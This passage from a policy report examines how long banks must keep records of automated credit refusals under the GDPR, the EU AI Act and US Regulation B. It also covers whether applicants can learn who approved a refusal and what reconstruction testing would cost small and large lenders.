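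She may not be entitled to the officer's name. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer asked which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled him to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. A court hearing her dispute may be able to order the bank to identify the officer, if the bank recorded who it was.

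The bank may have deleted some of these records lawfully. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary but sets no fixed period. The table shows the minimum storage periods under the laws described here. Other financial, tax or national laws may require longer periods.

| Record | EU, refusal in October 2025 | EU, new system after December 2027 | US, Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
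| Application and payslip | no fixed period | no fixed period | 25 months |
| Refusal letter and reasons | no fixed period | no fixed period | 25 months |
| Logs held by the bank | no fixed period | as long as financial services law requires | 25 months if used to evaluate her |
| Agent's logs held by the other company | no fixed period | at least six months, if the agent is high-risk | not specified |
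| File of the old model | no fixed period | not specified | not specified |
| Approver's name | no fixed period | not specified | not specified |

An American bank that deleted the payslip after 14 months would have broken the law. A European bank might not have, unless another rule required it to keep the payslip. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, the company running the agent could delete its log eight months before the woman complained. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so she could argue that six months is too short for a system whose decisions people may dispute for years, but the log would already be gone.

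Neither the AI Act nor Regulation B expressly requires the bank to keep a working copy of the old model. That could be the most serious gap in the law for an explanation of what would have changed the result. Once the woman has complained, the bank should stop deleting anything connected with her application, because a court may hold a later gap in the records against it.

### Paperwork and small firms

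One criticism of these duties is that they reward paperwork. A provider can write all the required documentation, and a bank can store every log, without anyone having tried to retrace how a refusal was reached. In its response, AEPROSER similarly distinguishes between having controls and being able to account for a decision when someone challenges it.

The EU responds that the documentation is meant for authorities. It must contain what they need to assess whether a system complies, and the 2026 amendments let bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain it through the market regulator. This is a fair response for systems as a whole but a weaker one for individual decisions, because the documentation doesn't have to name who approved them.

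Duties to explain are harder to satisfy with paperwork, because an applicant can compare the explanation with her own payslips. CK noticed that the explanation she received made no sense. But few people ask for one, and in CK's case more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the answer from the EU Court of Justice. A bank could therefore have poor records for a long time before a dispute exposed them.

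Other critics say the rules burden small firms. The EU partly agreed in 2026, acknowledging that compliance had become more burdensome than it expected. Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified documentation form and keep quality controls proportionate to their size. Slightly larger companies now also have lower maximum fines. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that the consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal on the amendments weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted more simplification.

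BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant refused by a small lender needs the same facts as one refused by a large lender.

Replacing paperwork with compulsory reconstruction tests would still burden small firms. To show a failure rate below 5%, the bank with 12,000 refusals a year would have to reconstruct 59 refusals without a failure, and a lender with 100 refusals would still need 45. If five of the small lender's refusals were untraceable, 45 is the smallest random sample that would have less than a 5% chance of missing all five. At ten hours per case, the test would take the small lender 450 hours and the large bank 590.

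Keeping the records is much cheaper than testing them. A law could require every lender to store the inputs, model version, lending rule and approver for each refusal, but require only larger lenders to test their records regularly. A supervisor could still ask a small lender to retrace two or three refusals during an ordinary inspection. That would be too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to find out if a whole category of information, such as the approvers, had never been recorded.
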